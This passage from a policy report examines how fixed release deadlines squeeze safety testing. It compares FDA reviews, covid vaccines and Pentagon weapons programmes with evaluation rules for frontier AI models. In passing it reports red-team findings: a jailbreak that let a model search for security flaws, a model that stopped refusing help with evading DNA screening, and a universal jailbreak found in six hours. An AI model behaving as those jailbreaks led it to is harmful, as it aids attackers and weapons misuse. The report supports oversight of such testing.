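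Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved the programme. The health department insists that the pilot continues and that the FDA is studying comments from the hearing. Either way, the agency's career scientists are again setting the timetable for the nine remaining drugs. The 1992 deadlines have lasted because the agency's income depends on them, but the one-month target was the commissioner's choice and could evidently lapse once he left.

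Nobody can yet say whether the voucher drugs are less safe. In the study by Downing and colleagues, the first safety problem typically emerged 4.2 years after approval, but none of the voucher drugs has been on sale under its new approval for a year and a half. Twelve drugs are also too few for a useful comparison. If they were as risky as those in the FDA's 2017 study, one or two would eventually receive a boxed warning, and several more would have to receive one to show that the fast reviews had done harm.

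### The covid vaccines and the 2020 election

The FDA faced a more public deadline in the autumn of 2020. President Donald Trump had said that a covid vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, expected to know by the end of October whether his company's vaccine worked. The FDA could have authorised it for emergency use within days of an early result.

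On 8 September the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, signed a joint pledge to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only after a large Phase III trial had shown that a vaccine was safe and effective. The pledge weakened the incentive to race, because each company had less reason to fear that a rival would apply first with weaker evidence. It was also good for business, since a company can't sell many doses to people who think it rushed its testing. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who said they would take a vaccine had fallen from 72% in May to 51% in September.

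The pledge did not specify how long the companies should watch for side effects. The FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers in a trial to have been observed for at least two months after their final dose. Its scientists chose two months because side effects of vaccines usually begin within six weeks. Pfizer had given its first volunteers their first dose in late July and their second three weeks later, so the rule made authorisation before the election practically impossible.

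The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month requirement anyway, in papers for a meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House then let the guidance through. Trump called it a "political hit job". Ten days later Bourla announced that Pfizer would not apply before the third week of November, because it would not have the safety data until then.

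Pfizer also gave up its chance of an early announcement. Its plan allowed a first look at the results after 32 volunteers had caught covid, but the company decided this was too few and discussed a change with the FDA. According to STAT, a medical news site, Pfizer's laboratory left samples in storage in the meantime and resumed testing them just after the election. By then there were 94 cases, and on 9 November Pfizer announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. Trump accused the company and the FDA of delaying the news to hurt him. The larger number of cases made the result much more reliable, but people can suspect political motives behind a decision to wait, too.

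Pfizer applied on 20 November, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, after its advisers debated the data in public. The Washington Post reported that on the day of the authorisation, the White House chief of staff told the FDA's commissioner to authorise the vaccine by evening or prepare to resign. The commissioner disputed this account. If it is accurate, the threat brought the decision forward by only hours, and the two months of observation were already complete.

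The vaccine was not authorised before the election, partly because the FDA had published a condition that anyone could check. An official who wanted to authorise it in October would have had to abandon that condition in front of the agency's advisers and the press. The companies' contracts didn't reward them for finishing before the election either. The government had agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only after the FDA authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered the doses.

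Two months of observation could not reveal every danger. In April 2021 American officials paused use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six of its roughly 6.8 million recipients, all women, developed a rare and serious kind of blood clot. About 22,000 people had received the vaccine in its main trial. At the rate known in April, the trial had only about a 2% chance of including even one case, and a longer trial of the same size would hardly have helped. Officials found the clots because they kept monitoring recipients after authorisation.

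Waiting also risked lives, since about 2,000 Americans a day were dying of covid by early December. To reduce the wait, the government and the companies made doses while the trials were still running. They risked losing money on doses they would have to throw away if a vaccine failed, but they saved time without shortening the tests. Pfizer's first lorries left its Michigan factory on 13 December, two days after the authorisation, and nurses gave the first injections the next morning.

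## What fixed fielding dates did to weapons testing

Outsiders rarely learn which planned tests an AI developer skipped. They know far more about some American weapons, because auditors have published both the tests planned and the tests carried out. Many of these audits come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. The best-documented cases are troubled programmes, so they can show how a fielding date (the date by which troops must have a weapon) damages testing, but not how often it does.

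### How the Pentagon tests what it buys

Developers of a major weapon first prove its main technologies, then design the whole system and build prototypes. Next, a factory makes small batches for testing and training, a step the Pentagon calls low-rate production, before full-rate production begins. Senior officials must approve each step, though rapid programmes can skip or combine some.

In developmental testing, which begins with the prototypes, engineers and test pilots check whether the design meets its specifications and look for the limits of safe use. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary crews use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as possible. According to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a group that campaigns against government waste, these tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it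 meets technical specifications. American law generally forbids full-rate production of a major weapon until the first operational tests are complete. An independent Pentagon office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees those tests and reports to Congress.

Concurrency means producing a weapon before testing ends. Some overlap saves time and keeps skilled workers at the factory. But if a test reveals a weak part after the factory has built 50 aircraft, all 50 need repairs. A fixed fielding date can make testing less useful even if officials don't cancel any tests, because the results may arrive after troops have the weapon.

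### The Osprey's missing test flights

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. On the night of 8 April 2000, during operational testing, an Osprey approached an airfield at Marana, Arizona. It was descending at about 2,000 feet a minute with little forward speed when it rolled over and crashed, killing all 19 Marines on board.

A rotor that sinks quickly at low forward speed can fall into the air it is pushing down and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state. In a helicopter this often ends in a hard landing. The Osprey has two rotors side by side, and if only one loses lift, the aircraft rolls sharply towards that side. The Pentagon's test director later wrote that when officials set the Osprey's flight limits, they knew it might enter vortex ring state but did not expect it to roll like this.

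Engineers planned to test how the Osprey handled in 103 conditions, each a combination of descent rate, speed and weight. The programme cut these to 49 for "cost and schedule recovery", according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001). Pilots flew only 33 of the 49. The 16 they missed were at high weights and at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots.

The crew had also exceeded a limit in the Osprey's manual, which warned against descending faster than 800 feet a minute at low speed. The accident might not have happened if the pilots had kept to it. However, the Navy's own evaluators concluded that, because the tests were incomplete, the manual did not explain the danger clearly enough. The flight simulator didn't reproduce the loss of control either. Pilots are more likely to respect a limit if they know breaking it can turn the aircraft over, but nobody can be sure this crew would have flown differently.

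Flight tests began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule because of aircraft modifications, unplanned maintenance and new test requirements. These problems explain the delay, but not why the programme recovered the time by dropping descent tests instead of moving the date. The documents give cost and schedule together as the reason, so it isn't possible to say how many of the 70 missing conditions were dropped because of the date alone.

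Officials made other concessions to keep the programme moving. Managers requested 21 waivers for the operational tests, including permission to leave out flying in icing conditions and air combat manoeuvres. Before the tests began, officials raised the required distance for a short take-off on land from 500 feet to 3,000. GAO thought managers across the Pentagon had a financial reason to make such concessions, because a failed test could make a programme look less attractive and expose it to budget cuts. That risk gives managers a reason to put off the hardest tests whatever the fielding date.

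A second Osprey crashed in December 2000 after a hydraulic leak and a software fault, killing four Marines. The defence secretary then postponed the decision on full-rate production. The Osprey did not fly for 17 months, and the new tests lasted from May 2002 until June 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

This time the programme was event-driven, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E (2004). Each block of tests began only after crews had completed the ones it depended on, and flight testing put fast descents first. A year later, DOT&E (2005) considered the dangerous region of flight well defined. The Pentagon approved full-rate production that September, nearly five years after the postponement. The descent tests accounted for only part of that time, because engineers also had to redesign the hydraulics, but the programme had certainly not saved any time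 by leaving those tests out earlier.

The Osprey has had fatal accidents since. GAO told Congress in 2026 that an Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight people. Investigators traced that crash to a gearbox failure, which descent tests would not have revealed.

### Interceptors for 2004

In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding a defence against long-range missiles in 2004. Interceptors in Alaska and California would each carry a "kill vehicle" into space, where it would steer itself into an incoming warhead. Prototypes had hit the target in five of eight attempts since 1999. The latest attempt had failed six days before the announcement because the kill vehicle didn't separate from its rocket.

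The Missile Defense Agency, which ran the programme, then made no intercept attempt for two years. It dropped some planned tests and repeatedly postponed others. This gap was partly technical, because the agency no longer trusted the substitute rocket used in earlier tests and the new one was late. But the fielding date stayed the same. In April 2004 GAO reported that none of the system's components had flown in the form the agency was about to field. Workers lowered the first interceptor into its silo in Alaska that July.

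When the agency resumed intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to leave the ground both times. A software fault caused the first failure, and a problem with launch equipment caused the second. The agency stopped to review its methods, and an interceptor like those in the silos first hit a target in September 2006. The agency also planned to remove early interceptors from their silos to replace suspect parts.

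The agency was more careful in programmes that had no fielding date to meet. Those programmes had the same leaders and much the same rules as the programme with the 2004 fielding date, so the difference is good evidence that the date mattered. In March 2006 GAO found that the agency had proved technologies step by step in programmes it was not about to field, such as an airborne laser. In the programme with the 2004 date, it had developed the technology, finished the design and produced interceptors at the same time, which GAO attributed to time pressure. But the Pentagon later cancelled the laser, so the more careful approach didn't produce a usable weapon in that case.

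A shortage of money is a less likely explanation, since the agency was spending roughly $8 billion a year. Technical difficulty explains many of the failures much better. According to *Missing the Mark* (2026), a critical report by the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense, the United States has spent over $450 billion on missile defence since the 1960s without demonstrating a reliable defence against intercontinental missiles. Most of that work had no deadline like Bush's. A later date would have let the agency discover more faults before it filled the silos, though hitting a warhead in space would still have been hard.

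The agency took a similar risk with a newer kill vehicle. It began installing the new version before testing it against a target, and the vehicle missed in both 2010 tests. Engineers traced the second miss to vibration that disturbed the guidance system in space, a fault that was hard to reproduce on the ground. The agency suspended deliveries, and the new version did not hit a target until June 2014. In 2012 GAO reported that the cost of confirming that it worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. Congress asked what the Pentagon would do if the repair failed its tests, and Defense Daily's *GAO Finds DoD Report Offers Limited Insight Into GMD Testing Options* reported that the auditors found the answer gave limited insight into the options.

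Supporters of the 2004 date could reply that an unproven interceptor is better than none. North Korea was developing long-range missiles, and when it prepared to launch one in the summer of 2006, the United States had a system to put on alert. The agency could also practise at the interceptor site in Alaska. This argument is reasonable when the alternative is no defence, provided that the people relying on the system know how little it has been tested.

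### Building the F-35 before testing it

The F-35 fighter's deadlines came from the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps rather than the president. Each service wanted to replace ageing aircraft and set a target date for its first combat-ready squadrons. To meet those dates, the Pentagon planned to build aircraft while testing was still under way. In 2006, GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter*, an annual audit required by Congress, reported that the plan covered 424 aircraft, at more than $49 billion, by the scheduled end of initial operational testing in 2013. When low-rate production began in 2007, almost all of a seven-year flight test programme still lay ahead. GAO accepted that some overlap between testing and production could help, but considered this much of it risky.

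Testers then found faults that engineers had to correct in aircraft already built. Cracks appeared in bulkheads during ground tests, and the hook that stops the Navy's version on a carrier needed a new design. By late 2012 pilots had made 2,595 of 7,727 planned test flights, GAO reported in 2013.

The F-35 shows the cost of concurrency more clearly than the other cases because the programme office estimated the cost of reworking finished aircraft separately. In June 2012 GAO put it at $373 million for the first four production contracts. Nine months later the estimate for the same contracts was about $900 million, or $15.5 million for each of the 58 American aircraft, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. The office expected another $827 million for the next six contracts, for a total of about $1.7 billion. A later estimate, given in an undated Inside Defense report,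 was only slightly higher at $1.76 billion.

In 2013 the Pentagon planned to spend $57.8 billion on 289 aircraft before developmental flight testing ended, according to GAO, and the $1.7 billion for rework is about 3% of that. Someone who badly needed the aircraft early might willingly pay 3% more for them. But aircraft waiting for repairs can't train pilots, and POGO's *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans* pointed out that the services might never fully upgrade some of the oldest ones. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice."

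Most of the F-35's problems had causes other than its early production dates. GAO linked the $1.2 billion overrun on the first four contracts partly to concurrency, but also to parts shortages and work done out of order. Software was a bigger obstacle, and GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) attributed further testing delays to it. By 2024 the programme was more than ten years late and $209 billion over its original plan, according to GAO. On any plausible estimate, rework could explain only a small part of that. The early production dates mainly determined how many finished aircraft each new fault affected.

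The Pentagon did let dates slip. From 2010 it repeatedly cut the number of F-35s it would buy in the next few years, and fewer then needed rework. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018), it planned to approve full-rate production in October 2019 with some critical faults still unresolved. It did not give that approval until March 2024, largely because the simulator for the last operational tests was late. By then the factory had delivered nearly a thousand aircraft classed as low-rate production. Operational testing did come before full-rate production, as the law required, but most of it no longer protected the people who had bought those aircraft.

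Something similar happened with a later upgrade to the F-35's computers. The Pentagon refused to accept new aircraft for a year, and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, stored them while testing continued. In July 2024 the Pentagon began accepting them with software that lacked some of the features, Defense One (2025) reported. Lockheed still earned part of the bonuses meant to reward punctual delivery.

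### The case for a fixed date

Many people who want to reform weapons buying think the Pentagon needs stricter dates. Dan Ward, a former Air Force officer, argued in *FIRE* (2014) that short deadlines and small budgets make engineers choose simple designs. *Competing in Time* (2021), a report by William Greenwalt and Dan Patt for two American think tanks, made a related case that time should be a central constraint, because slow programmes deliver weapons for a threat that has already changed. In a 15-year programme, every branch of the service can add a requirement that makes the weapon harder to test, whereas a two-year programme has to leave most of these requirements out.

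Delays in fielding equipment can also lead to deaths. In February 2005 Marines in Iraq asked for 1,169 vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, but their headquarters didn't act on the request. The Pentagon began buying such vehicles in large numbers only in 2007, when the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made them his top priority. In 2008 Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist working for the Marine Corps, estimated that the delay had led to hundreds of deaths. He was a strong advocate of the vehicles, and his figure depends on how many deaths they would have prevented. Still, an audit of testing won't count the troops killed or injured in unprotected vehicles while waiting for better ones.

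These mine-resistant vehicles are probably the best example of a fast programme that worked. Gates's officials set a goal of having 3,500 in Iraq by the end of 2007, soon reduced it to 1,500 without moving the date, and met the lower number. By the middle of 2009 the Pentagon had bought more than 16,000. It relied heavily on concurrency, ordering vehicles from several companies while testers were still setting off explosives under the first ones.

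The MRAP programme relied on better-understood technology than the F-35 did. Armies in southern Africa had used V-shaped hulls, which deflect a blast away from the people inside, since the 1970s, and American bomb-disposal teams were already driving similar vehicles in Iraq. In 2009 GAO credited the programme's success to proven technology, few requirements and competition between manufacturers. With several suppliers, the Pentagon could stop buying a design that did badly in tests without ending the programme. The F-35 had one manufacturer and depended on software that nobody had written yet.

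Tests of blast protection didn't measure how the vehicles handled on difficult ground. The vehicles were tall and heavy, and some rolled over on poor roads. Many were unsuitable for the mountains of Afghanistan, so the Pentagon ordered a lighter kind. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2012, the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan reported that units which replaced moderately armoured vehicles with the heavier ones did not have noticeably fewer deaths, a finding the Pentagon disputed. The economists also found that replacing lightly protected vehicles did save lives, which suggests that some protection was urgent but the most expensive version may not have been.

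More recent programmes have set similar deadlines but have often relied on unproven technology. Congress created the middle tier of acquisition, a rapid route for prototypes or weapons that should take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Eight of those 18 were still on the route, and seven of the eight still had immature technologies. GAO recommended that the Pentagon either start with mature technology or develop immature technology separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

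The Air Force's new hypersonic cruise missile is one of these rapid programmes. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reported that officials have cut its planned flight tests from seven to five and say the schedule still has "effectively zero margin". A serious failure would probably leave too little time for all five. The Air Force wants results from at least the first three before deciding whether to buy the missile in the 2027 financial year. This closely resembles what happened with the Osprey's test flights, except that the missile has no crew.

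Other programmes have moved the date. The Army will field its second battery of ground-launched hypersonic missiles at least six months late, partly because production problems delayed tests of a new version. Despite the rapid route, the Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. The reformers are right that this is too slow for some threats, but a deadline limits a weapon's scope only if someone removes the unproven parts at the start. Otherwise the programme reaches year four with the same technical problems and less time for testing.

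### Fewer people to check the tests

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the independent test office to cut its staff by more than half. He wrote that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and he estimated savings of $300 million a year. The move fits his later demand that AI models be in use within 30 days of their public release. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former officials said the cuts might speed up fielding but could remove a critical independent check.

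GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
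| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher count of 126 posts before the cuts, 106 of them filled, probably because it counts administrative staff differently. By either count the office had lost most of its posts by June 2025, and it has since regained only a few.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, GAO found. Some programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. The shorter list offset much of the staff cut, but there are still nearly four programmes per post, up from about three. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. The Pentagon also stopped work on a support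 contract, which disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

Rapid programmes get the least scrutiny. As of February 2026, only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the middle-tier route were on the office's list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff worried that the armed services could use that route to avoid some operational tests. The five-year limit on these programmes makes them more likely to run short of testing time, and they are now unlikely to have an independent tester overseeing them.

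Nobody has yet connected the cuts to a faulty weapon. The staff who described the risk have an interest in keeping their office large, and the armed services still run their own tests. Hegseth's supporters can point out that a large test office did not prevent the F-35's problems. But the office reported that the Osprey was susceptible to sudden loss of control before the planned production decision, so Congress and the defence secretary could read that report when they considered whether to wait. The harm from a smaller office would be missing reports, which are hard to count.

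### Golden Dome and the summer of 2028

In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a system of ground, sea and space-based sensors and interceptors meant to protect the whole United States from missiles. He said it would be fully operational before his term ended in January 2029. The Pentagon now aims for a first capability by the summer of 2028 and a complete system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

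So far Golden Dome's scope has changed more than its first fielding date. Axios' *The ups and downs of Trump's Golden Dome gambit* (2026) reported that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told Congress in April 2026 that if space-based interceptors that attack missiles soon after launch are not "affordable and scalable, we will not produce it". The first phase will concentrate on deterring an attack on the country's leaders or a limited strike by a rogue state, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*. Reformers hope deadlines will narrow programmes in this way. A modest system made mostly of existing radars and interceptors could be ready by 2028 with much less new testing than the original plan needed.

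The testing is harder to judge because officials have released few details. Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said in November that its command and control system had "passed with flying colors" in several tests. Some other parts of the programme are late. GAO's *Can DOD’s Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026) reports that a network of missile-tracking satellites is behind schedule and over its first cost estimates. GAO also recommended stricter checks of whether the satellites' technology is ready and a single schedule for the whole network, according to *GAO flags risks in Space Development Agency’s missile-tracking satellite program*, reposted by the Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space.

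The Missile Defense Agency will lead the testing of the combined Golden Dome system. The agency completed only 65–70% of its planned deliveries and tests in the 2018 financial year (Federation of American Scientists, *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups*) and missed its test plans again in 2022 (Airforce Technology). If it completes a similar share of the Golden Dome tests, the Pentagon will either postpone the summer 2028 date or declare the system ready before finishing the tests. GAO also found that simulations for the agency's next long-range interceptor don't fully represent how troops would use it (*Missile Defense*, 2024), so simulations may not make up for the missing tests.

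A funding shortfall could cut testing short before the 2028 deadline does. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion for the programme through a separate bill that Congress may not pass, and only $398 million through the normal budget. In August, officials said that further tests depended on 2027 funding, DefenseScoop reported. Holmes said in November that programme officials were not concerned and had already committed all their money for the 2028 goal. Senate appropriators want to add $9.4 billion to the normal budget and have asked for an independent cost estimate. Guetlein has put the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

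Guetlein argues that the shield is urgent because every new layer makes an enemy less sure that an attack would succeed. He told the Senate that even a partial shield strengthens deterrence. If he is right, the shield could be useful before anyone has proved that it works, as long as enemies think it might. That also gives officials a reason to announce successes and keep failures secret, but an American president deciding whether to rely on the shield in a crisis would need to know about both.

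## Rules that reserve time for testing

A rule protects testing from a fixed release date only if it requires the date to move when testers run short of time. In the earlier example, the developer planned to release its system in week 26 but finished building in week 24 instead of week 20. A rule guaranteeing testers at least four weeks would move the release to week 28, while a rule allowing them up to four weeks would still let the developer release in week 26, after two weeks of testing. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers recommends a minimum, while a US executive order of June 2026 sets a maximum.

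### Europe's 20 business days

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to reduce those risks. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and were the first binding requirements of their kind, according to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act doesn't specify how long an evaluation should take, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers to give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most of these risks and most ways of testing for them.

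The code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act's rules for these models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a ten-day window wouldn't automatically break the Act, because the 20 days are only an example and the developer decides how much time each test needs. Charnock and colleagues overstate the rule when they at one point call the period a requirement.

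Among testing windows of stated length since September 2024, only METR's access to GPT-5 has reached 20 business days. If developers gave testers that long, the testers would find considerably more. Under the simple formula used earlier, a fault that takes an average of three weeks to find has a 72% chance of being missed in a one-week test and a 26% chance in a four-week test.

The code doesn't define when the 20 days begin or how close to final the tested version must be. The developer in the example could hand over an unfinished system in week 22, release the final one in week 26, and claim to have given its testers four weeks. The testers would have spent half that time on a version engineers were still changing.

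The code also lets a developer skip outside evaluation entirely if it searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any, although the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A model is exempt too if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different danger, score no higher on simple benchmarks apart from minor gains that don't matter for safety, and have no known differences that could materially increase the risk.

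The condition about known differences favours a developer that hasn't looked for any. Before SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, its evaluators had no reason to think that the model would stop refusing requests for help evading DNA screening. The code calls for a safety margin to cover such uncertainty, but the developer decides how wide it should be.

The developer must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report that states what access and resources it gave its evaluators. The office can therefore learn how long testing lasted even if the public can't. It normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale, but it may accept the full version up to 15 business days later if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer immediately explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The office might then not learn until three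 weeks after the launch that the testing window was very short.

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written a standard for their own work, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the network's launch, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio and RAND, among others. AEF-1, as quoted by miclchen, states that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to assess substantially new systems.

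AEF-1 mainly gives evaluators a reason to refuse a rushed evaluation or to tell readers that the conditions were poor. Apollo refused a rushed evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, and it told readers that the conditions were poor when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra. Neither decision stopped a release. The standard is not a law, and a developer that dislikes it can look for a less demanding evaluator.

As well as time, the standard calls for enough access to the model, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and freedom to choose methods and present results, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Under a rule that set only a number of days, a developer could easily comply by giving evaluators access for a month but setting the usage limit so low that they could finish only a few days' work.

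Adan and colleagues looked at twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint testing exercises. In one exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks about fraud and phishing, but there is no record of it running the models itself. Extra testing time would do little for an evaluator that depends on a partner to run its tests.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) addresses a related problem: a developer may restrict access after a review has begun or prevent evaluators from following up a worrying result. It recommends setting out access rights in the contract, though it notes that nobody can foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need.

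### American access before release

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It set up a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public does.

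The length was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order states it doesn't authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The president probably couldn't have created such a system alone. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block one that had no basis in a statute.

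Later that month, the government intervened in two releases without waiting for the framework. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from other users, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government imposed the ban because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable search for security flaws. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, delaying the general release at the government's request.

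| American measure in 2026 | Who sets the length | Clock starts | Clock stops | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access under the June order | Developer and government, up to 30 days | When the government gets the model | On release to trusted partners | Either, because the scheme is voluntary |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Government | 12 June, after release | 1 July, after Anthropic improved its jailbreak detection | Government |
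| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 26 June | 9 July, on general release | OpenAI, at the risk of a dispute |

The withdrawal lasted until Anthropic had a working remedy, not for a fixed period, which made it closer to an event-driven decision. But nobody had published the test that Anthropic needed to pass. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help than other public models did. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because no formal testing preceded it and it disrupted customers who already relied on the model. The legal basis was also doubtful. A Harvard Law Review essay calls export-control law a strained fit and notes that in May 2025 the government rescinded the rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled items.

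The delay to GPT-5.6 may have let SecureBio finish its biology tests before the general release. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government access to become the long-term default, but it was working with officials on a repeatable process.

### Extra time or a new deadline

Whether the order's 30 days add testing time depends partly on what happens when they run out. If the FDA hasn't finished reviewing a drug by its deadline, the drug stays off the market. Under the executive order, by contrast, a developer can release its model on day 31 even if the government's testers haven't finished.

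The order doesn't give METR or Apollo any access, but they may still gain from it, because a developer could let them test during the same period as CAISI, the US government's testing centre. CAISI had a week each with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so a full 30 days would be about four times as long.

Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days of government access. If a developer adds a month to its schedule, all testers get more time. If it keeps the release date and hands over an earlier checkpoint, the government gets its month, but no one gets more time with the final version. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that falls behind in building the model can also make up the lost time by shortening the government's access. The order probably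 gives government testers more time with some models, particularly for cyber tests, but it doesn't guarantee them any.

The developer's freedom to refuse may also be smaller than the text suggests. The June withdrawal showed developers what the government could do to a model it disliked. The Commerce Secretary reportedly wrote afterwards that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". According to the centre, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't check what officials may demand or when they must stop.

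Critics disagree about the remedy. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the order lets the same officials set the standard and decide which models meet it, and it wants outside research centres to assess the models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any compulsory checkpoint because a future administration could use it for political ends. It prefers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier's suggestion that developers agree to give CAISI access to models with important new capabilities a few weeks before release. That would need no new law, but a developer in a hurry could withdraw when the extra weeks mattered most.

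### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, began as a stricter bill, but the governor negotiated changes that made it similar to California's law. Neither law sets a minimum number of days for testing.

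California's law could still make a voluntary promise binding. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, notes that a framework under SB 53 must describe how the company uses international standards and accepted best practice. A developer could adopt the EU's 20 business days in its framework, and California could then fine it up to $1 million for giving testers less time. But the maximum fine is only 1% of the $100 million payment in the earlier example. The developer may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

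Illinois will check compliance more directly. From January 2028, it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire independent auditors and publish summaries of the auditors' findings, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor could find out whether a company gave its testers the time it had promised. The audit may come long after the model's release, but the prospect of one makes false claims about testing riskier.

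### Gates that open on evidence

GAO has long recommended that major weapons programmes pass three event-driven gates, each of which is postponed if the evidence isn't ready. Engineers should prove the main technologies in realistic conditions before full development begins and finish at least 90% of the design drawings before the detailed design review. The factory should have its processes under control before production starts.

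According to the National Academies, the US Air Force's test master plan for a weapon contains thresholds, criteria for judging results, and the points at which officials decide whether to continue. The office that manages the weapon also writes the plan, so it can set easy thresholds. Officials can also relax a threshold later, as they did when they increased the distance the Osprey was allowed for a short take-off.

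Under the EU's code, developers promise to continue developing, selling or using an AI model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. They must define measurable levels of risk in advance, but they choose the levels and judge the results themselves, without needing an outside evaluator to agree.

For AI models, a gate also has to specify how hard testers must search. If the only condition for release were that red teamers had reported no universal jailbreak, a developer could meet it fastest by hiring a few of them for an afternoon. AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, so the model could have passed after a five-hour search. A better condition would be that experts of a stated standard had searched the version customers will get for, say, 200 hours without finding one.

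### Restarting the clock

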